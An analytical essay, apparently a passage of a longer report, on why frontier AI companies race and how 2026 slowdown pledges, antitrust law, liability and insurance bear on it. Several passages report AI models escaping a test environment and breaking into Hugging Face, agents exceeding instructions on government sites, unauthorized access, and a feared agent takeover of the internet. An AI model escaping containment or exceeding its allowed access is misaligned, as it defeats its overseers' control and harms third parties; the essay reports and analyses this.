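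On December 1, 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release and two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman told staff that OpenAI was in a "code red" of its own. He assigned more people to improve ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including plans for advertising. A company that mainly wanted quick revenue would have been reluctant to delay advertising. But investors who valued OpenAI for its hundreds of millions of users might have approved, and Goldman notes that OpenAI was hoping to raise another $100 billion.

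### Meta and its shareholders

Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so shareholders who dislike his plans can sell their shares but can't dismiss him. If investors still determine how fast Meta moves, we would expect him to cut spending when the share price falls.

He did so once. On October 27, 2022, Meta's shares fell by about a quarter after it reported weak results and forecast capital spending of $34 billion to $39 billion for 2023. Within two weeks the company announced 11,000 layoffs. By February 2023 it had lowered the forecast to between $30 billion and $33 billion, and the shares rose sharply.

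He has since been much less willing to cut spending. Meta's shares fell about 11 percent in April 2024 when it raised its spending forecast for the year to as much as $40 billion, but it still spent about $39 billion. The shares fell by a similar amount in October 2025, after the company said spending would grow even faster in 2026. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly double what it had been a year earlier.

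These later decisions count against the idea that investors control Meta, but 2022 is an imperfect comparison. In 2022, many shareholders were angry about spending on virtual reality, not AI, and Meta's revenue was falling. By late 2026, revenue was growing by 26 percent a year, which makes heavy spending easier to tolerate. Zuckerberg may have stopped listening to shareholders, or they may have had less to complain about.

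Share prices are not a reliable record of what investors want. On October 22, 2026, after Meta's latest results, Euronews' *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (2026) reported a rise and credited AI for the company's growth. Less than five hours later, *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat* (Moadel, 2026) reported a fall and blamed the cost of AI. Meta had also just paid billions of dollars in legal settlements. A journalist could easily have found a reason for either movement.

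Meta's persistence doesn't help us choose between the other three accounts, since each predicts that Zuckerberg would keep spending. In September 2025 he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow would be a bigger risk. Someone in a structural trap might say this, but so might someone who badly wanted to be first. His unusual voting power may not matter much, since Satya Nadella, whom Microsoft's shareholders can remove, has also raised spending enormously.

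Siegler reports that by August 2026 the heads of Microsoft and Amazon had both said they were comfortable with others leading at the frontier. Both companies own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they make money if either succeeds. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, owning part of a rival lowers a company's enmity towards it, which should make the company less willing to take risks to win. A leader who mainly wanted to be first would not be satisfied with a share of another company's success.

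If these two chief executives mean what they say, ordinary financial motives explain their companies' behaviour better than ambition does. But Siegler points out that it is easy to be relaxed about the lead when one doesn't have it. Both companies were also still trying to build frontier models.

### DeepSeek before and after outside investment

DeepSeek used to be the obvious example of a frontier company without outside investors. Liang Wenfeng funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, from its founding in 2023 until 2026. During that time it became one of China's leading developers and quickly followed OpenAI with a reasoning model.

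DeepSeek could manage without investors partly because it spent so little. The company said the computing power used to train its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, but it was still very low by American standards. The first step of the investor argument, that a frontier company must keep raising money, didn't apply to DeepSeek for its first three years.

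That changed in June 2026, when DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan, or $59 billion. Liang supplied about 20 billion yuan, more than anyone else, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. A second round in the autumn valued the company at about 615.5 billion yuan, and the investors' joint vehicle now owns 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The investors include the internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the state-owned phone company China Mobile. State capital provided 27 percent of the money and technology companies about 42 percent, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*, published by the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体).

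Liang still seems to be firmly in charge. If everyone in the first round paid the same price, the outside investors from the two rounds together own a little under a quarter of the company.

DeepSeek's first three years show that a company can develop AI quickly without any outside investor demanding it. Investors may still influence other companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have followed a much more expensive plan. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was also an investor, though one with unusual freedom to ignore revenue.

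It is harder to say which of the other accounts fits him best. At a meeting in May 2026 he told prospective investors that DeepSeek wanted to do whatever would make its models more intelligent, and nothing else. People raising money usually talk more about profits, so his remark is somewhat better evidence of conviction than most statements to investors. But investors who expect general AI to be worth trillions might have found it more attractive than a sales forecast. And a company with that aim would still have to watch OpenAI closely, because each new American model showed what was possible.

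DeepSeek's new investors make it possible to compare the company before and after it took outside capital. If outside capital causes haste, DeepSeek should now hurry its releases or put more effort into products that make money. Yicai Global reports that attention has already turned to whether the company can deliver commercial results. But DeepSeek also has much more money for computing power, which could make it faster even without pressure from investors.

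### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, is in roughly the opposite position to DeepSeek in its early years. It has taken billions of dollars from investors, but it set out to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. If investors always need growing revenue, we would expect them to have either stayed away or soon demanded a product.

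They did neither for at least two years. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that the chip maker Nvidia bought a large stake in the company in July 2026, when the company still had no product. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) put the investment at $5 billion and the company's valuation at about $32 billion. Nvidia reportedly also got a rare look at the company's secret research.

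So some investors will wait for revenue, at least when backing a famous scientist in a market this excited about AI. They may do so because their shares can rise in value long before the company earns anything.

Investors who are willing to wait for a product may still want more powerful AI soon, though. Safe Superintelligence said the deal would let it increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months. 余 notes that it had previously relied mainly on Google's chips. Nvidia sells the chips for the expansion, so it has a reason to want a bigger computer even if it doesn't care when Safe Superintelligence starts selling anything. The founders had planned to move fast from the beginning, so investors didn't have to persuade them.

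The company also faced competition for staff, which can affect a developer even if it has no customers. In 2025 Meta hired away its chief executive, Daniel Gross, and Sutskever took over the job.

In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $7 billion, might soon show its first product. Sutskever had already told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he might change the company's plan, because developing AI could take longer than expected and because he saw value in letting the world experience powerful AI. An early launch could therefore reflect his own reasons or pressure from investors. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know whether anyone had made funding conditional on a release.

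### Changes of leader

The substitution test is hard to apply because frontier companies rarely replace their chief executives. Emmett Shear's three days in charge of OpenAI in November 2023 were too short to show anything. Three longer-lasting changes are more informative, but each happened around the same time as another important event.

In March 2019 Altman, who had been dividing his time between OpenAI and Y Combinator, became OpenAI's chief executive. Four months later Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, and OpenAI began building much larger models. The ambition account would predict roughly this sequence, but OpenAI created its for-profit arm in the same month that Altman took over, and his colleagues had been planning a huge expansion since 2017. He may have been unusually good at raising money for an existing plan.

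The Chinese technology company Alibaba replaced Daniel Zhang with Eddie Wu in September 2023. Wu made AI one of its two main priorities. In February 2025 the company promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous ten years combined. Yet Zhang had already launched Alibaba's chatbot in April 2023 and had said he would build the technology into all the company's products. The spending plan also came a few weeks after DeepSeek's success had alarmed and excited the industry. Wu probably pushed harder than Zhang would have, but nobody knows how much of the increase was due to him.

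Google co-founder Larry Page stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive in December 2019, and Sundar Pichai replaced him. The pace of the company's AI work did not obviously change. But Pichai had run Google since 2015, so the handover is a weak test of whether founders' ambition drives the race.

Google is more useful for the opposite comparison, in which the leader stays the same and the situation changes. Sundar Pichai wouldn't promise De Freitas and Shazeer a release, but he declared a code red a year or so later. His character can't explain the change, though it may explain why he was cautious at first. A more impatient chief executive might have released LaMDA in 2021, and the public race would then have begun a year earlier, with Google in front.

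One complication is that Page and his co-founder, Sergey Brin, came back for several meetings in December 2022, where they reviewed Google's AI strategy, approved plans and suggested ways to add chatbot features to its search engine. Page had long wanted more AI in Google's products. Around 2008, when an executive showed him a new Gmail feature, he asked why it couldn't write the email automatically. But the founders returned because Pichai invited them in response to ChatGPT. Their enthusiasm may have added to the speed-up, but they had been enthusiastic for years before Google sped up.

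### What a verified mutual pause would need

No case yet matches the last row of the table. Siegler noted in August 2026 that AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down, and none of their pledges later that year amounted to a verified pause by all the main developers. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because only a mutual pause would directly test the claim that each company would stop if the others did.

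The pause would be a good test only if it included every competitor that a company says it fears, which for many American companies includes Chinese ones. The company would also need a way to check that its rivals had paused, such as inspectors who could see how much computing power they were using and for what. Monitoring public releases would not be enough, since a developer could stop releasing models and keep training them.

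The pause would also have to last long enough. A company might finish a training run that was already under way because it had paid for most of it, but that would be a much weaker excuse if the company was still starting new runs a year later.

A company's position in the race would also affect what we could infer from its willingness to pause. Even a founder desperate to win might welcome a pause that preserved the company's lead. We would learn more if a company in second or third place slowed down voluntarily. If a law forced every developer to stop, we would learn only that they obeyed it.

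Negotiations over such a pause could provide evidence before it began. A company that wants to stop but doesn't trust its rivals should be willing to accept intrusive inspections in return for the right to inspect them. One that thinks delay causes deaths should object to the length of the pause, even if the inspections are perfect. If a company is racing because of investor pressure, its managers should worry most about paying for computing power they can't use, and an offer to postpone those payments might change their minds. An ambitious founder might accept the inspections, the length of the pause and the postponed payments, but resist any terms that would leave someone else ahead.

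## The 2026 slowdown pledges as a test

In the second half of 2026, leaders of several frontier companies said AI development should slow down, and OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their own work. A verified mutual pause would test the structural account directly, but no one arranged one. The companies' actions still show whether they would give up any speed while their rivals kept going.

### Employees' statement and OpenAI's first pauses

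In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people could understand or control it. It said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration." Many of the signatories help set the pace of AI development, including Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

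The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. They did not ask anyone to slow down, so signing the statement required very little sacrifice from the companies. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

OpenAI stopped some of its work that same month because of a security incident, not the statement. During a test of their hacking abilities, its models escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), the company immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then let the runs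 resume one at a time under tighter controls.

OpenAI had another reason to be careful. On August 7 it said that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release. That pause lasted two weeks, but the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18.

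Anthropic didn't join in, saying on August 14 that the safeguards described in its 186-page report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a bit of a "script flip", because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public. OpenAI may have paused first because its models had caused the more serious incident, which is a simpler explanation than the difference in the two companies' leaders' attitudes to risk. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorized access to other systems during testing, but only after the company had accidentally given them internet access.

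Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause. Several senior safety and ethics staff had recently left. If he is right, competition for staff was pushing OpenAI to be more careful, even while competition for customers pushed it to go faster.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He cited the recent acceleration in AI progress and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for slowing down. He wrote that the models had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets unrelated to their task and sacrificing themselves for the group. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable group of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet.

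Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, to check its safety practices and examine how it trains its models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need help from governments because some forms of coordination raise antitrust problems. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies, but it did not commit to any slowdown. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

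Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis said within hours that they agreed. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government.

This was a fair challenge, because a company whose leaders think it is going too fast can at least slow itself. Even if a company that slows down alone only falls behind, as defenders of the structural account usually reply, its leaders aren't excused from taking steps that would barely set it back. The leaders' quick agreement is weak evidence of anything, because it didn't require any of them to act.

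AI shares fell. Altman also postponed OpenAI's flotation, for which the company had still been preparing in August.

Two weeks after the essay, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The company had disclosed on September 25 that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. In one case, agents looking for information at the Securities and Exchange Commission had posted their findings, which were already public, elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

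That same week, Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about the dangers of AI, but he told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes." Companies waiting for the government to make everyone slow down now had good reason to expect that it would not do so soon.

On September 28 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The same day, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

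### New models, then new delays

OpenAI's second training pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). If so, the pause began several days before the company announced it. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI first said publicly on October 23 that training had resumed. By then it had tightened security and cut off the models' internet access.

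The companies released many new models that autumn. On November 18 Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, although Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's essay. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, soon after shelving GPT-6.1, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the same month. These releases didn't break a promise, because no one had promised to stop releasing models. The companies had probably done much of the training for them before September.

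OpenAI adopted a version of Amodei's first step. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess the company's models and safeguards. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules that cover interviews with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that the company's stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

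It then began to propose limits for the whole industry. On November 23 Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reported that the limits could depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower scores being better. Outsiders could check a model's perplexity, but a developer could make the model much more capable through later training without lowering its perplexity.

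On November 30 Anthropic and OpenAI both made announcements. In the second part of his essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company was prepared to delay further if necessary. It would also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

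Anthropic said it wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees off the teams that make its models more capable, some of them to work on alignment.

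OpenAI's announcement concerned a more distant future. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI." Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the companies would have to agree on these limits and put safeguards in place before each further step. This could eventually restrict OpenAI far more than a six-week delay, but it doesn't require OpenAI to do anything until its competitors agree, so for now it is much weaker evidence of restraint.

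### How much time the companies gave up

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up almost half of its lead. He also wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The same delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead that size.

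The delay looks much smaller beside the pace of AI progress. Anthropic postponed the start of one training run by six weeks, and Google released four models in about that much time. In September Amodei had argued that even an extra year or two would let researchers greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is about 12 percent of one year. He had also thought that a dangerous group of agents might be possible within six to twelve months, and almost three of those months had passed when he announced the delay.

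The waiting period probably sets Anthropic back even less, because the company can continue its research with older models. If a new model makes research 20 percent faster, doing without it for 14 days sets the company back by a little over two days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the setback is seven days. The wait would therefore matter more if AI really were speeding up its own development, which Anthropic designed the wait to slow.

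Some of OpenAI's less noticeable measures may be a greater burden over time. In August it estimated that its new monitoring system needed computing power equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored models used. With a fixed number of chips, this would leave about a sixth less computing power for the models for as long as the monitoring continued. OpenAI also said its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research."

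### Delaying alone in a competitive market

In the strictest version of the structural trap, no company will ever slow down alone because it would lose too much. The delays count against this version. Anthropic postponed its training run even though it thought its rivals were close behind. Its safety policy firmly commits it to delay on its own only when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, so it seems to have done more than it promised.

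A company with some slack could delay briefly on its own despite strong competitive pressure, and still want a longer delay if its rivals joined. As an invented example, suppose that each week of delaying alone loses the company 4 points, because a rival becomes more likely to finish first. The first week of extra safety work gains it 10 points, the second 9, the third 8, and so on. It should then delay for six weeks, because the seventh would only break even. If all its rivals delayed by the same amount, the delay wouldn't make a rival more likely to finish first, and the company would want to delay for ten weeks.

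If this version of the structural account is right, companies should delay for longer when their rivals do too. Anthropic's delay may be an example. RogerDearnaley, commenting on a LessWrong post about it, pointed out that OpenAI had already lost a similar amount of time to safety problems that autumn, and thought Anthropic was also less worried than before about Chinese companies catching up. If so, Anthropic could slow down without expecting to fall far behind. But two companies pausing a few months apart could easily be a coincidence.

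OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence about the trap because they followed security failures. A company with no rivals might also stop training if its models were breaking into other people's computers, if only to avoid lawsuits and angry customers. Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay, which makes it better evidence of restraint, provided the delay was real.

Competition could also spread good practices, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top." When job candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The history of embedded evaluators seems to fit this pattern. Anthropic committed to them in September, and OpenAI began its pilot two months later. However, a White House agreement on superintelligence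 had also encouraged similar steps across the industry, so OpenAI may have been responding to the government.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this recruiting effect exists but thinks it doesn't justify Anthropic's effort to stay in front, which encourages rivals to hurry as well as to copy its safety practices. He considers those practices badly inadequate anyway. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can influence others from second place, though less strongly.

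RogerDearnaley's comment helps show what Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree about. He imagines someone who thinks things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds very powerful AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic had a one-in-three chance of winning, staying in the race would raise the overall chance of a good outcome from 60 to about 67 percent. But if its presence made everyone hurry enough to lower both the 80 and 60 percent chances by more than about 7 percentage points, it would do more good by leaving. Amodei evidently thinks the harm is smaller than that, and Mowshowitz doubts it.

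### Ambition, belief and money

The continued releases fit all four accounts, and the delays rule out only extreme versions of them. A founder who cared only about being first would not have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra or moved researchers away from improving the next model, but an ambitious founder with a comfortable lead might do both, particularly if he also wanted a reputation for making AI safe.

The delays count more clearly against the belief that speed is a duty. Someone who thought people were dying every week for lack of better AI would need a very good reason to wait six weeks. But the belief that careful developers must stay ahead of worse ones fits Anthropic's behaviour well. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. A company that believed this would slow down, but by much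 less than its lead over China. It would also spend some of the time protecting its model weights from theft, as Anthropic did. Protecting the weights also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, so it doesn't show which concern mattered more.

The evidence on investors is mixed. Going public lets early investors sell their shares and raises a lot of money for the company, so investors with tight control over OpenAI would probably not have let Altman delay it. But they might have preferred to wait if they thought falling share prices would lower OpenAI's valuation. The fall in share prices suggests that some investors expected a slowdown to cost them money, though many other things also affect prices.

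Anthropic went ahead with its own record flotation two months after its chief executive publicly called for slower progress. The buyers may not have minded a slower pace, or they may not have believed it would happen. Anthropic disclosed its training delay 11 days after the shares began trading. We would expect this timing if managers feared that investors would dislike the news, although the prospectus had already warned investors of possible delays.

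### Four readings of the pledges

The simplest reading is that the companies' leaders are sincere. They came to think the danger was greater, and they are slowing down as far as they think they can. Amodei's change of mind had identifiable causes, and Anthropic gave up some time and moved staff. People can also believe in a danger and still respond to it inadequately.

The companies may also want favourable regulation. A company that already pays for outside evaluators benefits if the law makes its competitors pay for them too, and embedded evaluators are one of the five elements that Amodei wants in a federal law. But he also says that states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and that following the law should not protect companies from liability for harm, which is the opposite of what a company that mainly wanted easy rules would ask for. A company caught in a structural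 trap would also ask for rules that bind everyone, so the request alone does not show bad faith.

The pledges could also be marketing. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quoted Amodei's announcement on the forum LessWrong. A commenter called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining some new models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of their training anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake delay. Amodei himself says that a reputation for responsible practices attracts staff and customers, so a delay could be both real and good for business.

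Finally, a leading company might want limits on the rate of progress to protect its lead, since they could make it harder for others to catch up. Amodei promised in his September essay more time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This motive would explain why Anthropic and OpenAI both favour limits. It explains Musk's agreement less well, since his company trails them, though a trailing company might welcome a slowdown that gave it time to catch up.

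Early 2027 should help to separate these readings. The table applies them to Anthropic, which has given a date for its next training run.

| Reading | The new model's safeguards aren't ready in January | Congress passes no AI law | A rival takes a clear lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere concern | Delays again | Keeps the evaluators and the waiting period | Keeps its standards, unless it thinks falling behind would be more dangerous |
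| Wants favourable rules | Delays if lawmakers are paying attention | Drops the most expensive measures | Supports rules that would burden the rival |
| Marketing | Starts training and announces that the safeguards are ready | Keeps the cheap measures that people notice | Says less about slowing down |
| Protecting a lead | Delays only while it is still ahead | Tries to get the other companies to agree to limits | Stops supporting limits |

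If Anthropic starts training on time because its safeguards are ready, we will learn little. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, argued in August that pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable standard rather than waiting for a fixed period. On that view, Anthropic could start in January and still be sincere, but to judge that, outsiders would need to know what the standard was and whether the company had met it.

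The timing of the delay made Heather A. Cam, another commenter on the LessWrong post, suspicious, because the new Congress also meets in January and has several AI bills to consider. A company hoping to influence those bills would have a good reason to look careful for a few months, so its behaviour after Congress votes on or drops them will be more informative than its behaviour before.

Embedded evaluators could answer Archimedes's question sooner. Amodei has promised them access that would let them check whether Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November and what it used its chips for instead. They would also need to be free to publish what they find.

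## What each explanation implies for remedies

Lawmakers will probably have to act before anyone knows for certain why AI companies race, so they need to know what each remedy would do if the explanation behind it were wrong, as well as if it were right.

| Suspected cause | Remedies | How they would work | If the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural trap | Verified agreements, common rules, an antitrust waiver | Each company can slow down knowing that its rivals will too | Leaders or investors who want the race won't agree to slow it, and may use the waiver to run a cartel |
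| Ambition | Boards able to dismiss the chief executive, limits on founders' votes, divided authority | Someone can overrule a founder who wants to be first | The founder's successor faces the same rivals and races too |
| Belief | Argument, evidence of danger, professional norms, employees who refuse | Leaders and staff come to want a slower pace | If money decides, companies replace the people who change their minds |
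| Investors | Liability, insurance, disclosure, ownership forms that protect a mission | Haste costs investors money, or they lose the power to demand it | Founders who control the votes can ignore shareholders and carry on |

Some remedies for one cause make another worse. The founders of Anthropic and Meta hold most of the votes at their companies, which lets them ignore shareholders who want faster growth. Taking those votes away would restrain an ambitious founder, but it would also give more power to impatient investors.

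### What an agreement would need

An agreement to slow down needs more enforcement in some games than in others. In the earlier stag hunt, with a 20 percent risk of disaster, a company loses 100 by building alone, so it needs only inspections that show its rival is holding back. In the prisoner's dilemma, with a 5 percent risk, a company gains 50 by cheating on a rival that keeps the agreement. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty must exceed 100 to outweigh that gain.

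Companies in a deadlock would not sign such an agreement, but a government could impose one. In the earlier deadlock, a penalty averaging more than 90 would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. Ambition can raise this figure a lot. If two founders each valued winning at 900, with a 20 percent risk of disaster, the penalty would have to average more than 540. Founders who want to win that badly may accept a fine in order to win, so a government might need the power to stop the model itself.

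### Antitrust law and the request for a waiver

American companies can't simply agree to slow down, because the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts usually condemn some agreements automatically, such as those to fix prices or restrict output (*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A good motive may not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety.

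Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023) describes four ways for AI companies to pause when one of them finds dangerous capabilities in a model, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each. If every company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, the risk is small because there is no agreement. A contract to pause together carries considerable risk. Companies could also hire the same outside auditor, who would tell all of them to pause when one company's model failed. One company's failure would still restrict another's output, but the auditor's independence might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. Finally, if a law required the pause, companies that obeyed it would not violate antitrust law.

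Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold safety talks, while Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. The Associated Press reported both positions in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Chatbot subscribers had sued the four companies on September 18, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement.

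According to Felstead, such a case depends on whether there was an agreement. Courts have held that competitors don't break this part of the law merely by watching each other and acting alike. Several chief executives endorsed an essay within hours, but that seems weak evidence of an agreement, and the companies kept releasing models all autumn. But even a weak lawsuit can lead lawyers to advise their clients to say less to each other.

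Altman is right about a lot of safety work. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models without a waiver, and any company is free to delay its own model. Amodei's request matters more for promises to slow down if rivals do, which are necessary if the structural account is right. Felstead thinks even OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start assisting it might have broken the law in practice, because the rival would have had to agree to the help.

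In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Guidance would tell companies which kinds of cooperation federal agencies consider acceptable. But state attorneys general and private customers can also bring antitrust cases, and federal guidance would not stop them. Guidance might therefore give companies enough protection to share test results, but not to agree to a joint pause.

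Congress has also considered narrower protection. A bipartisan bill announced by the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) in July would let developers share information about security threats and coordinate their responses, with safeguards against anti-competitive behaviour. The bill would help developers defend their models against theft and copying, but it isn't meant to slow them down.

The experts' caution makes sense if the structural account is wrong. Suppose two companies each spend $20 billion a year to release two new models, because customers move to whichever model is newest. If they agree to release one model a year, each saves $10 billion and neither loses customers to the other. Customers wait longer for better models, and the companies can call the delay a safety measure. The public gains something if the companies use the extra time for testing, but otherwise the agreement is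 an ordinary cartel. A waiver could reduce this danger by requiring companies to publish the terms of their agreement, admit government officials to the talks and never discuss prices or customers. It could also expire after a year or two unless the companies show how they used the extra time.

### Changing who decides or what they think

If the race comes from founders' ambition, someone has to be able to overrule them. A company could give its board the power to dismiss the chief executive, make the founders' extra votes expire after several years, or let a separate committee block releases.

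Altman's quick return to OpenAI in 2023 shows that a board needs more than the power to dismiss a chief executive. It also needs a successor whom employees would accept and suppliers who will keep their contracts. Even then, the successor would face the same competitors and computing bills. Similarly, a safety committee can stop a reckless release, but if each delay loses the company customers, directors will be tempted to appoint more agreeable members.

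If evidence of danger persuades both companies in the two-company model, it can turn their prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, which makes an agreement much easier to keep. If it persuades only one, the other will still build, and the persuaded company will follow.

Employees can also refuse to do work they consider dangerous, but a company can usually replace a single engineer who resigns. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October, and that one of them believed they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. This is one side of a dispute, but the fear of dismissal would discourage others from refusing whether or not the account is true.

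Employees have far more power when they act together, as OpenAI's did to bring Altman back. But his return also protected the value of their shares, whereas refusing to train the next model would probably reduce it. Professional rules might help by making refusal normal, as it is for structural engineers asked to sign off an unsafe building. If engineers at only some companies followed such rules, though, investors could move their money to the others.

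### Liability and insurance

Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause, which gives investors a financial reason to want them to be careful. Its main weakness is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could earn an extra $30 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion. But the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected loss is only $10 billion, less than the $30 billion it would gain by releasing early.

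Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap. If the company had to buy $4 trillion of cover, an accurate premium would be at least $40 billion, more than it would gain by hurrying. But no private insurer could pay a claim that large, and a payout would be useless after a disaster that killed everyone. Insurance is better suited to accidents that cost tens of billions of dollars, although precautions against them might also prevent some of the worst disasters.

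Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers do enough to outweigh this effect. They can charge riskier customers more, inspect them, make them bear part of any loss, and refuse to cover those who ignore safety rules. They can also pay for safety research. But competition among insurers can produce its own race to the bottom, in which they underprice policies to win customers or settle for superficial checks.

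For frontier AI, Trout therefore favours a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes, with one specialized insurer covering the few major developers. Ideally the insurer would be a mutual, owned by its customers, so that each AI company would share the cost of its rivals' accidents and have a reason to check on them. The proposal would bar a company from relying on an insurer that it owned and that covered nobody else. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea. But his argument applies to more than one cause of the race, since he counts both competition for market share and overconfident founders among the problems that insurance might correct.

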